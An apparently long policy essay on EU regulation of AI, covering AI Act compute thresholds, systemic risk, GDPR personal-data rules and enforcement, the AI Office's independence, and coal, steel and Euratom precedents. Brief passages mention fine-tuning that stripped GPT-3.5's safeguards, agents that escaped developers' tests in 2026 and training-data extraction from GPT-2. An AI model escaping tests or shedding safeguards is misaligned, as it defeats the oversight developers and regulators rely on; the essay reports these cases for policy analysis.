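The larger model took six times as much computation, but the difference in performance was much smaller. Meta reported that the smaller model scored 86% and the larger 88.6% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The test probably understates the gap, because it was already too easy to separate strong models well. Despite the similar scores, the Act presumes systemic risk only in the larger model.

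The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve processors in advance anyway. The Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release, so the approximation can be too low.

### Where the category begins, and who answers for a modified model

The Act sets no compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, so the Commission's guidelines add an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model still counts if its training used less than 10^23 FLOP.

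The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP as the approximate amount of compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the approximation above, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. One example model in the guidelines, also cited in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. That takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Yet the Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general.

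The figure also reflects a choice about whom to regulate. The Commission changed the value it had proposed in its public consultation, explaining that the example models below 10^23 came from academic and other non-commercial researchers and did not represent the models the Act should cover. The guidelines do not bind companies, and the Court of Justice could read the definition differently.

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For the largest Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic risk threshold. In its *General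 FAQ*, the European Commission therefore expects most companies that adapt models not to have a provider's duties.

This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, suggests looking instead at how much a modification changes the model's behaviour, or whether it prepares the model for a high-risk use. A test of behaviour would catch a modification like Qi's, but a company could not apply it by calculation alone.

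### Why training compute is losing its value as a measure

The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a level of capability that changes over time, but the threshold is fixed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. At fourfold annual growth, a leading model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have a successor trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. The threshold therefore catches more and more models that are well behind the frontier.

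Carey counted about 25 models above the threshold in 2025 and expected the European Commission to adjust it often. The Commission must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but its *Article 51*, a copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has the original figure. The provider of a large but outdated model can ask for an exception, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

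Distillation causes the opposite error. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which can give it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the smaller model probably inherits the larger one's risks even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines close part of this gap by treating a model that a provider distils from its own as part of the original model's lifecycle, with the same duties. This rule does not apply when another company does the distilling.

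Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as much if it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer run may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, but the training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases. Carey warns that shifting computation to this stage could make models more capable while lowering the figure used in the law.

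Supporters of compute thresholds accept that they are crude but argue, in Meyers and colleagues' summary, that regulators can measure compute objectively and early, and that outsiders can verify it. The threshold is also only a first filter, because the Commission can designate a model below it after considering factors such as its autonomy, the tasks it can learn without more training and its number of business users. A company that distils a dangerous model to just under 10^25 FLOP therefore avoids the stricter rules only until the Commission notices the model and designates it.

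Meyers and colleagues, whose project received support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, suggest using the number of users as an alternative. They argue that user numbers reflect how many people a risk could reach and are harder to manipulate. But this measure would have missed Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026, when only a few dozen organisations could use it. User numbers are better for estimating how far a common fault would spread than for identifying a model that could do great harm even with few users.

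### Regulating developers instead of models

Some critics would make the company, rather than the model, the main object of regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes selecting companies by, for instance, how much they spend on AI research and development. A selected company would have duties covering its whole operation, including models it uses only internally. It could not escape those duties by replacing one model with another or by distilling a large model into several small ones.

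California combined the two approaches in a 2025 law, SB 53. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger companies must also report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

A company test would make it easier for the EU's AI Office to deal with cases like the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in the summer of 2026. The Office would not have to establish whether each model was on its way to the EU market, because both companies already sell other models there. But a test based on spending would miss a small company with a distilled model, and it would need careful rules on subsidiaries. The more it covered research that never leads to a sale, the less the EU could rely on its internal market power to justify it.

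It seems best to attach some duties to the company and others to the model. Protecting weights against theft and reporting incidents depend mostly on how a company is organised, so its size or spending can reasonably trigger those duties. A test of whether AI can help with cyberattacks has to be run on a particular model. The GDPR already works somewhat like this, since it places duties on the controller but requires each use of data to be judged separately.

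### Is systemic risk too open a category?

Carey also objects that the Act uses systemic risk to stand for what nobody yet knows about these models, and so makes that uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by what the best models can do at the time. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP cannot learn from that threshold which harm it is supposed to prevent. The Act also sorts models into only two classes, with or without systemic risk, although EU risk regulation is usually meant to match duties to the size of the danger.

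Carey argues that the companies that create the risk fill in much of the missing content. They helped draft the code of practice, and they carry out the assessments themselves. They are likely to focus on risks that engineers can measure. Carey's example is the third draft of the code, which moved fundamental-rights risks to a list that companies only had to consider. The duties also apply mainly to the model, so an application built on it may cause systemic harm while facing only light rules.

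The science behind a law can also change. Carey recalls an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was meant to let small fish escape. Experts later concluded that catching the large fish damaged the stock, because it removed the animals most likely to produce large offspring. A rule for frontier models might likewise require a safety measure that later research shows to be useless or harmful.

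The best defence of a general definition is that a closed list would already have failed. A list from the 2021 proposal would have predated ChatGPT, and one from 2023 might well have omitted hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company's servers. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have chosen such a general definition mainly for its flexibility.

Procedure also limits this openness. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the stricter duties begin only when it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Developers also have a fair idea of where to start, because the final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

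But the code lets each company set its own criteria for how much of these risks is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. Carey's objection is much stronger here. Changing capabilities are a good reason to keep the list of risks open, but they do not justify letting two companies with equally dangerous models choose different safety levels. The Commission could set minimum safety levels for the risks it already understands and leave the rest open.

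### Data protection has its own treaty article

Article 16 TFEU gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data and requires Parliament and the Council to adopt data protection rules by the ordinary legislative procedure. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the treaties, repeats the right and requires organisations to process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another basis in law. The EU could not abolish the purpose requirement by amending the GDPR, because the Charter would still contain it.

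No treaty or Charter article does the same for AI. The EU can protect personal data for its own sake, whereas its rules for frontier models have to help the internal market. Data protection was once in a similar position, since the 1995 Data Protection Directive rested on the EU's power to legislate for the internal market. Article 16 took its present form only with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. The member states could give AI its own article in the same way, but all of them would have to ratify it.

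The AI Act does cite Article 16 alongside Article 114, but only for a small part of its content. Its preamble, reproduced in *Recital (3)*, limits this legal basis to rules on personal data that restrict certain AI uses in law enforcement:

- identifying people at a distance from their faces or other physical features;
- assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime;
- sorting people into categories on the basis of biometric data.

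One of these rules bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 38* shows. None of the rules concerns the development or sale of general-purpose models.

The choice of legal basis affects which countries the rules bind. Denmark and Ireland negotiated special treaty positions on police and criminal justice, so the Act's police rules under Article 16 do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part. The rules for general-purpose models bind both countries in full because they rest on Article 114. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites only Article 114. It also inserted a provision on detecting bias, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, and detecting bias can involve sensitive personal data. A market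 law can evidently deal with personal data without relying on Article 16.

Article 16 could support somewhat more AI law than it does now. The EU could use it to require developers to remove medical records from their training data, but not to require a test of whether a model helps to make a nerve agent, because that danger would be the same if the model were trained without personal data.

### Is personal data really so clearly defined?

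The law on personal data, like the law on AI, is imprecise about what it covers. The GDPR's definition of personal data has existed in similar words since 1995, but judges and scholars still disagree about its limits.

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice addressed this in 2016 in *Breyer* (C-582/14), in which the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. Internet providers assign these numbers to connections and often change them. The website operator could not tell from the number alone who had visited, but the internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data for the operator if the operator had legal means, reasonably likely to be used, of obtaining the provider's information. German law appeared to provide such means, through the authorities, after a cyberattack.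 The address would not be personal data for the operator if the law prohibited identifying the visitor, or if doing so took a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

In "The law of everything" (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that this broad approach could eventually cover almost all information. Even rainfall data could relate to identifiable people, for example, if a city combined it with records of how crowds behave in a street full of sensors in order to influence people there. Purtova worried that nobody could comply with such demanding rules for everything. Rather than reduce protection, she proposed that the law address harms caused by information, whether or not the data is personal.

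The Court took a more relative view in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025. After winding down Banco Popular, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors about sharing comments with Deloitte.

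The Court held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, so the same file may be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. But the SRB had the key, so it had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the change. They argued that it went beyond the Court's case law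 and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Supporters can reply that a company should not bear every GDPR duty for people it cannot identify. Their case is weakest for data brokers, which could pass coded data along until it reached someone who could match it to names.

AI is changing the boundary between personal and anonymous data. Robin Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could infer details such as a person's location, income and sex from Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy on its first guess. Such details do not always identify someone, but they make identification easier. As models improve, more supposedly anonymous text may become personal data without any change to the GDPR.

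The difference in clarity is therefore smaller than it first appears, and in one respect the rules for models are clearer. A developer can calculate in minutes whether its training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, while a company with a coded customer file may need legal advice on whether the file is personal data for each recipient. The GDPR is clearer about whom it protects, because personal data must relate to an identifiable person, who then has rights such as access and erasure. Classifying a model as having systemic risk does not identify who might be harmed, or how.

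### When the model itself contains personal data

The two laws overlap when a model can repeat information about people from its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce one person's name, email address and phone number. Unlike a customer database, a model's weights do not contain readable records, so regulators had to decide whether the weights could count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data.

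The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and authorities must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use.

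If the weights contain personal data, even storing or copying the weights counts as processing. A person could ask for erasure, though a developer cannot delete someone's data from a model as it would delete a row from a database. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority might order it to delete the training data or the model. But if the developer makes the model anonymous before using it further, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data that users typed in.

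The SRB judgment, which came nine months later, makes these questions harder. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and a hospital downloads them. The developer has the training data and staff who know how to extract it from the weights, while the hospital has neither. The hospital could argue that the weights are personal data for the developer but not for itself, and the Commission's proposed definition would strengthen its case. An opponent could reply that anyone can find extraction methods online and use them on a downloaded model. The Court has not decided this question.

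These hypothetical models show that the two laws select different things:

| Model | General-purpose under the AI Act? | Personal data in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on patient letters, which sometimes repeats a name | No | Yes |
| Weather model trained on satellite measurements | No | No |
| Large language model that reveals private addresses when testers press it | Yes | Yes |
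| Large language model from which nobody can realistically extract personal data | Yes | No |

The remedies differ too. Retraining the third model without the addresses might satisfy the GDPR, but the model could still write malicious software, and a filter that blocks requests for such software would leave the addresses in the weights. If a data protection authority ordered the developer to delete the model because of unlawful training, a good result in the AI Act's safety tests would be no defence.

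## Does the difference change who should enforce the rules?

The EU enforces the GDPR mainly through national authorities, whereas only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. National authorities have argued over data protection cases for years, but seldom about what counts as personal data. This counts against one possible explanation for the different arrangements, which is that 27 authorities can all apply a settled definition of personal data, while a single body has to decide what an open term like systemic risk means.

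### From a complaint to a binding decision

Every member state has at least one data protection authority, and people can complain to it free of charge. A case is cross-border if a company processes data through establishments in several member states, or through one establishment in a way that substantially affects people in several. The authority where the company has its main EU establishment then leads the case. For Meta, Google and many other US companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The arrangement is known as the one-stop-shop, and it works like this:

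1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where users are affected.
2. These authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If none of them does, the draft binds them all.
3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).
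4. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one month or, in complex cases, two.
5. The lead authority has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

A case against Meta went through all of these steps. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook in Austria and Instagram in Belgium. Users had to accept new terms to keep their accounts, and Meta argued that these terms were a contract that allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. In October 2021 the Irish authority circulated a draft decision on Facebook that largely accepted this argument but proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million because Meta had not explained its practices clearly enough.

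Ten of the 47 authorities concerned objected to the Irish regulator's drafts. On 5 December 2022 the Board decided that Meta could not rely on the contract for personalised advertising, and told the Irish regulator to raise the fines. The regulator adopted its final decisions on 31 December, four years and seven months after the complaints, and fined Meta €390 million in total. The Board had also told it to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. The regulator thought this exceeded the Board's powers and sued, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in January 2025.

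Everyone in this dispute accepted that Facebook held personal data, but the authorities disagreed about whether Meta had a legal ground for using it and how much Meta should pay.

### Where the time goes

Formal disputes are rare. Lead authorities had circulated about 1,500 draft decisions by late 2023, according to the Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR, but the Board had to settle only nine disputes over them. Eight concerned Irish drafts, mostly in cases against the largest platforms.

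Disagreement among the authorities also explains little of the delay. In the Facebook case, 40 of the 55 months had passed before the other authorities saw a draft. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, more than six years after the original complaint, and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, after an inquiry that took three years and eight months. No other authority objected to either draft.

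Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, cite a claim by noyb's founder, Max Schrems, that the Irish authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. Their paper appeared on 1 September, and the claim about Google was out of date by 21 September, when Euronews reported in *Irlanda, autorità per privacy sanziona Google per 403 milioni di euro* (2026) that the Irish authority had fined the company. Zenner and Koomen also show that authorities use their powers unevenly. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish authority 281 and the Italian one 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

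The EU has responded with a regulation on GDPR procedure, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 26 November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*) and which will apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox 2025). It sets common criteria for admissible complaints and gives both sides clearer rights to be heard. The lead authority will have to share a summary of the key issues early, so that other authorities can object before it spends years investigating the wrong ones. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases.

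Under these limits, the Facebook draft would have been due within 27 months, over a year sooner than it came. Objections and a Board decision could still add several months. The regulation also covers only new cases. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* notes that complaints lodged before April 2027 will not benefit.

### How Italy acted against ChatGPT

A company without an establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it. OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a software bug exposed some users' data. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

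OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if the company took certain measures. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an age check and let people opt out of having their data used for training. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

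The penalty took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before training its models on personal data. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, where it had set up a subsidiary in March 2023. The Irish authority formally recognised the establishment on 15 February 2024. Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole Italian decision on 18 March 2026 for this reason alone, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that pending cases move to the lead authority if a company gains an EU establishment before the final decision.

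The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the file on continuing infringements and keeping those it considered finished before February 2024. The court rejected this division because the Garante would have to examine the substance of each infringement before knowing whether it had the power to do so.

Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the ruling could leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Italy lost its power when OpenAI set up its Irish establishment, but they doubt that Ireland gained any power over conduct that had ended by then. The law firm ADVANT Nctm sees less of a problem in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), because it thinks the file "merely changes hands". The court's rule is easier to apply, but Christakis and Monga have some support in the text of the GDPR, which defines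 cross-border processing as taking place in the context of an EU establishment's activities. OpenAI had no such establishment in 2022. They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

The Board did little to fill the gap. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations, and in April 2023 the Board created a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. The Board could not decide the matter itself, because without a lead authority there was no draft decision for other authorities to dispute. Other authorities later passed their files to Ireland. By March 2026 none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

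National authorities can still act against companies that have no establishment in the EU. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, partly over its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. About a dozen authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek in parallel. Christakis and Monga point out that, under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of these cases by having an establishment recognised before any authority issued a fine.

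A model provider cannot do this under the AI Act, because the Commission is responsible wherever the company has its offices.

### Expertise and speed

Central supervision makes the best use of scarce experts. If 27 authorities each tried to test frontier models, they would compete for the same specialists and send OpenAI much the same questions. Zenner and Koomen say most member states lack the expertise to supervise the AI Act.

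But a central team of experts does not have to make the final decision. The EDPB already runs a pool of specialists who help national authorities with difficult cases. The AI Office could likewise test a model and give the results to a national authority, which would decide what to do. This would work quite well for a complaint about a particular application, but poorly for a recall, because 27 authorities could draw different conclusions from the same test.

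The Italian case suggests that national authorities are faster at the start and the Commission is faster later on. The Garante could act within ten days because data protection authorities may restrict processing before they finish investigating. Ireland's data protection authority also moved quickly when it used urgent powers. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. The AI Act's articles on models do not expressly provide for such interim orders.

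After that, the Commission has the advantage of not having to establish which authority is competent or wait for objections from other countries. This removes one cause of delay but not the others. Google's appeals against a Commission fine over its shopping service lasted more than seven years, and Zenner and Koomen report that the conduct continued throughout. National fines are no safer in court. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon. The court largely accepted the infringements but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

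### Is the AI Office independent enough?

Article 16 TFEU and Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights require independent authorities to supervise data protection. The Court of Justice applies this requirement strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could oversee the authorities that supervised private companies. It held that the risk of political influence alone was enough to breach the requirement. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The Commission brought both cases.

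No such requirement applies to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* that the Office's lack of its own legal personality and protected resources raises doubts about its independence. The Commission also wants European AI companies to succeed. If a project that it had recognised as a frontier AI priority produced a dangerous model, one part of the Commission would have to restrict work that another part had promoted.

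Zenner and Koomen worry more about foreign policy. They report that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in 2025 after the US threatened tariffs, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026. They slightly overstate the case when they say that no equivalent independence requirement exists at EU level, because Article 17 TEU forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. That rule protects the AI Office from an order by the French president, but it doesn't stop a commissioner from delaying enforcement to save a trade deal.

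National authorities can also come under pressure, despite their legal independence. Ireland has an economic interest in the US companies it hosts, and Zenner and Koomen criticise it for appointing a former Meta lobbyist as data protection commissioner. But if one national authority gives in to pressure, others can object and take the dispute to the Board. Nobody has that option if the Commission decides not to pursue a model provider.

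Central supervision could be independent, as it already is under the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Zenner and Koomen propose turning an existing executive agency, which manages health and digital programmes, into an independent enforcement agency with powers over model providers. They expect this to require neither a treaty change nor a standalone legislative proposal. That seems optimistic, because executive agencies work under the Commission's control and the regulation that governs them excludes tasks requiring political discretion.

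### Who hears about a local harm?

People harmed by an AI product are more likely to contact a national authority than the AI Office. A Slovenian who finds that a chatbot gives out her home address can complain to her national authority in Slovenian and challenge a rejection in a Slovenian court. The AI Act gives her no comparable way to complain about the provider of the underlying model.

National authorities can therefore notice problems that a laboratory test would miss. The Garante received several reports about deepfakes in 2025 and found many platforms that could imitate a person's face or voice, according to Garante Privacy (2026). It then issued a warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff. The AI Office would have learned little about who was using a model against whom from the model's general ability to edit images.

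This kind of local knowledge will probably become more important. Meyers and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, shift much of the risk to how they are deployed. An agent that can only draft letters for a housing office is much less dangerous than the same agent with permission to cancel tenancies. They also note that providers of models without systemic risk do not have to share information about serious incidents with the companies that build on those models. A fault could therefore appear in several countries before anyone connected the cases.

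### Two regulators and one model

The AI Office and a data protection authority can investigate the same model for different reasons, and their demands may conflict. Suppose the AI Office wants a developer to keep users' conversations for a year to trace attempts to build malicious software, but the Irish data protection authority considers a month long enough. Neither can overrule the other, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties in place.

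The Court of Justice addressed a similar overlap in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. As Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, the Court allowed competition authorities to consider whether a company had complied with the GDPR, but required them to coordinate with data protection authorities under the duty of sincere cooperation. A competition authority must consult the data protection authority and cannot contradict its decision on the same conduct. The AI Office should probably follow the same approach, though the Court has not yet said so.

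The overlap extends to AI systems. Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, the Garante supervises certain high-risk systems, including some used by the police. An Italian draft decree that Garante Privacy (2026) reviewed in July would require other AI authorities to coordinate with the Garante and share relevant information.

Zenner and Koomen propose a permanent forum of the EU-level bodies, including the EDPB, ENISA and the AI Board, which the Commission would chair without a vote. An informal version met for the first time in January 2026 but has no basis in legislation. A forum could have identified the conflict over conversation logs before the developer received two incompatible orders, though it could not have forced either regulator to give way.

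### Does an open object need a central enforcer?

The argument for a central enforcer is strongest when the enforcer also has to decide details that the law leaves open. The AI Act does not specify how safe a model must be, so the authorities of the 27 member states could each set a different standard for a model that its developer sells throughout the EU. One regulator can set a single standard and change it when the technology changes.

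Other EU laws show that regulating something loosely defined does not by itself require central enforcement. National authorities enforce the EU's general product safety rules, which cover everything from toasters to toys and require only that products be "safe". The European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, even though banks are fairly well defined and are selected mainly by size. The number of firms and the reach of their failures explain these arrangements better. A few large banks can endanger several countries at once, while no central office could inspect every seller of consumer products.

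The same reasoning applies to the GDPR and the AI Act. Millions of organisations, including small clubs, process personal data, so most GDPR enforcement has to be national. Only a few companies build frontier models, and testing those models takes rare skills. That would justify central supervision even if the AI Act defined every risk exactly.

An open object affects what kind of central body the EU can use, because *Meroni* makes it harder to give an independent agency a vague standard to apply.

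The case for central supervision is much weaker for harms that depend on local use. If a benefits office in Malta uses a chatbot that misreads Maltese, a Maltese authority is more likely to hear about it and understand the mistake. It may still need information about the model, so Article 75 of the AI Act lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without that information. The Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so this procedure has been of little use so far.

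## What do coal, steel and nuclear fuel show about joint control of a resource?

European states have twice given a common institution power over a strategic resource itself, beyond supervising the companies involved. The 1951 treaty on coal and steel let the institution limit production and ration supplies. The 1957 Euratom treaty on nuclear energy gave a common institution a monopoly over contracts for nuclear fuel and legal ownership of the most dangerous materials. Many of these powers could work for AI chips and data centres, but they would mostly fail for model weights, because a common authority cannot ration a file that every holder can copy.

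### Who decided in a crisis?

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created the European Coal and Steel Community. The members of its executive, the High Authority, swore to serve the general interest rather than their own countries, according to CVCE (2004), a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. The treaty (CVCE, 1997) gave the High Authority separate powers for gluts and shortages.

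Under Article 58, the High Authority had to set production quotas if demand fell so far that the Community faced a "manifest crisis" and milder steps, such as influencing prices, were not enough. It needed the Council's consent first. A company that exceeded its quota risked a fine of up to the value of the extra production. The High Authority could also charge a levy on high output and use the money to support companies whose production had fallen too far.

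Article 59 covered serious shortages. The Council could decide unanimously how much coal and steel should go to the industries themselves, to exports and to other users. The High Authority then drew up production programmes that companies had to carry out. If the Council could not agree unanimously, the High Authority itself divided the supplies among the member states according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the supplies were produced. A country therefore could not keep coal just because it had mined it. A company that diverted supplies could be fined twice their value.

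The rule for deadlock is probably the most useful part of this treaty for designing a compute authority. Under Article 59, if a government vetoed a proposal, the High Authority made the decision instead. If the same rule applied to compute, Ireland could not keep all its data centre capacity for itself during a shortage by vetoing every proposal to share it, so it would have a reason to compromise.

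The High Authority did all this without owning any mines or steelworks, since Article 83 left their ownership unchanged.

### Why did ministers refuse in 1959 and agree in 1980?

In the late 1950s, European mines could not sell all their coal because customers were switching to oil and cheaper imports, and Belgian mines were in particular trouble. According to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*, the High Authority wanted to declare a manifest crisis, which would have let it set quotas and restrict imports. The Council refused in May 1959, with France and West Germany among the opponents. Governments were increasingly relying on their own tax, customs and trade measures. At the end of 1959, the High Authority partly sealed off the Belgian coal market, which protected Belgian mines but gave up part of the common market in coal.

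The Community used Article 58 for steel in 1980, after a voluntary agreement among steelmakers to limit production had collapsed. The Council gave its consent in October, and the European Commission, which had by then taken over the High Authority's work, imposed quotas that lasted until 1988 for some products. It set each company's quota by applying a percentage cut to its past production. With a 20% cut, a steelmaker whose past production was 100,000 tonnes a quarter could produce 80,000 tonnes.

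The legal power was essentially the same in both crises, but the governments' interests differed. In 1959, quotas would have required French and German mines to cut production in a crisis that hit Belgium hardest. In 1980, steelmakers were losing money in most of the Community. A power to ration compute that depended on ministers' consent would probably also fail if a shortage mainly hurt a few small countries. A deadlock rule like Article 59's, which Article 58 lacked, would help.

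### Euratom's monopoly over supply contracts

Euratom's founders expected uranium to be scarce. Article 52 of their treaty, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Article 52* (2016), therefore requires a common supply policy based on equal access and bans practices meant to secure a privileged position for certain users. It also creates a Supply Agency with two powers:

- A right of option gives the Agency first claim on ores, source materials (mainly natural uranium) and special fissile materials (plutonium and enriched uranium) produced in the member states.
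- An exclusive right to conclude supply contracts covers the same materials, whether they come from inside or outside the Community.

If supplies run short, the Agency shares them out. It has its own legal personality but little independence. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission gives it directives and can veto its decisions. A company that objects to how the Agency uses either power can take the matter to the Commission, which must decide within a month.

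The expected uranium shortage did not arrive, and the Agency never became the central buyer that the treaty describes. In 1960 it introduced a simpler procedure for natural uranium, which the European Court of Justice sets out in *Commission v France* (Case 7/71, 1971). The user chose a supplier, negotiated the contract and sent it to the Agency, which was deemed to have concluded it unless it objected within eight days. Nuclear power companies still negotiate their own contracts, but a contract is valid only if the Agency concludes it.

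The Agency can use this position to influence what companies buy. In the 1990s it limited a German nuclear operator's purchases of uranium from the former Soviet Union, to prevent too much dependence on one source. The EU courts rejected the operator's challenge.

Enriched uranium was harder to buy jointly because the United States was almost the only supplier. France argued in *Commission v France* that the US Atomic Energy Commission demanded the name of the user and the intended use for every purchase, and that the Agency therefore never made a common contract for several users. Anthropic's vetting of customers for Mythos 5 creates much the same problem for a joint buyer of AI access.

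The Community still gained something by dealing as one party with the United States. The Court found that the Agency's role under a 1958 agreement with the US government had guaranteed equal access for users in different member states. But Europe reduced its dependence on American enrichment mainly by building its own plants. France first built a plant for its military programme, and the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands later set up the enrichment company Urenco under a separate treaty.

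### Ownership, inspections and weapons

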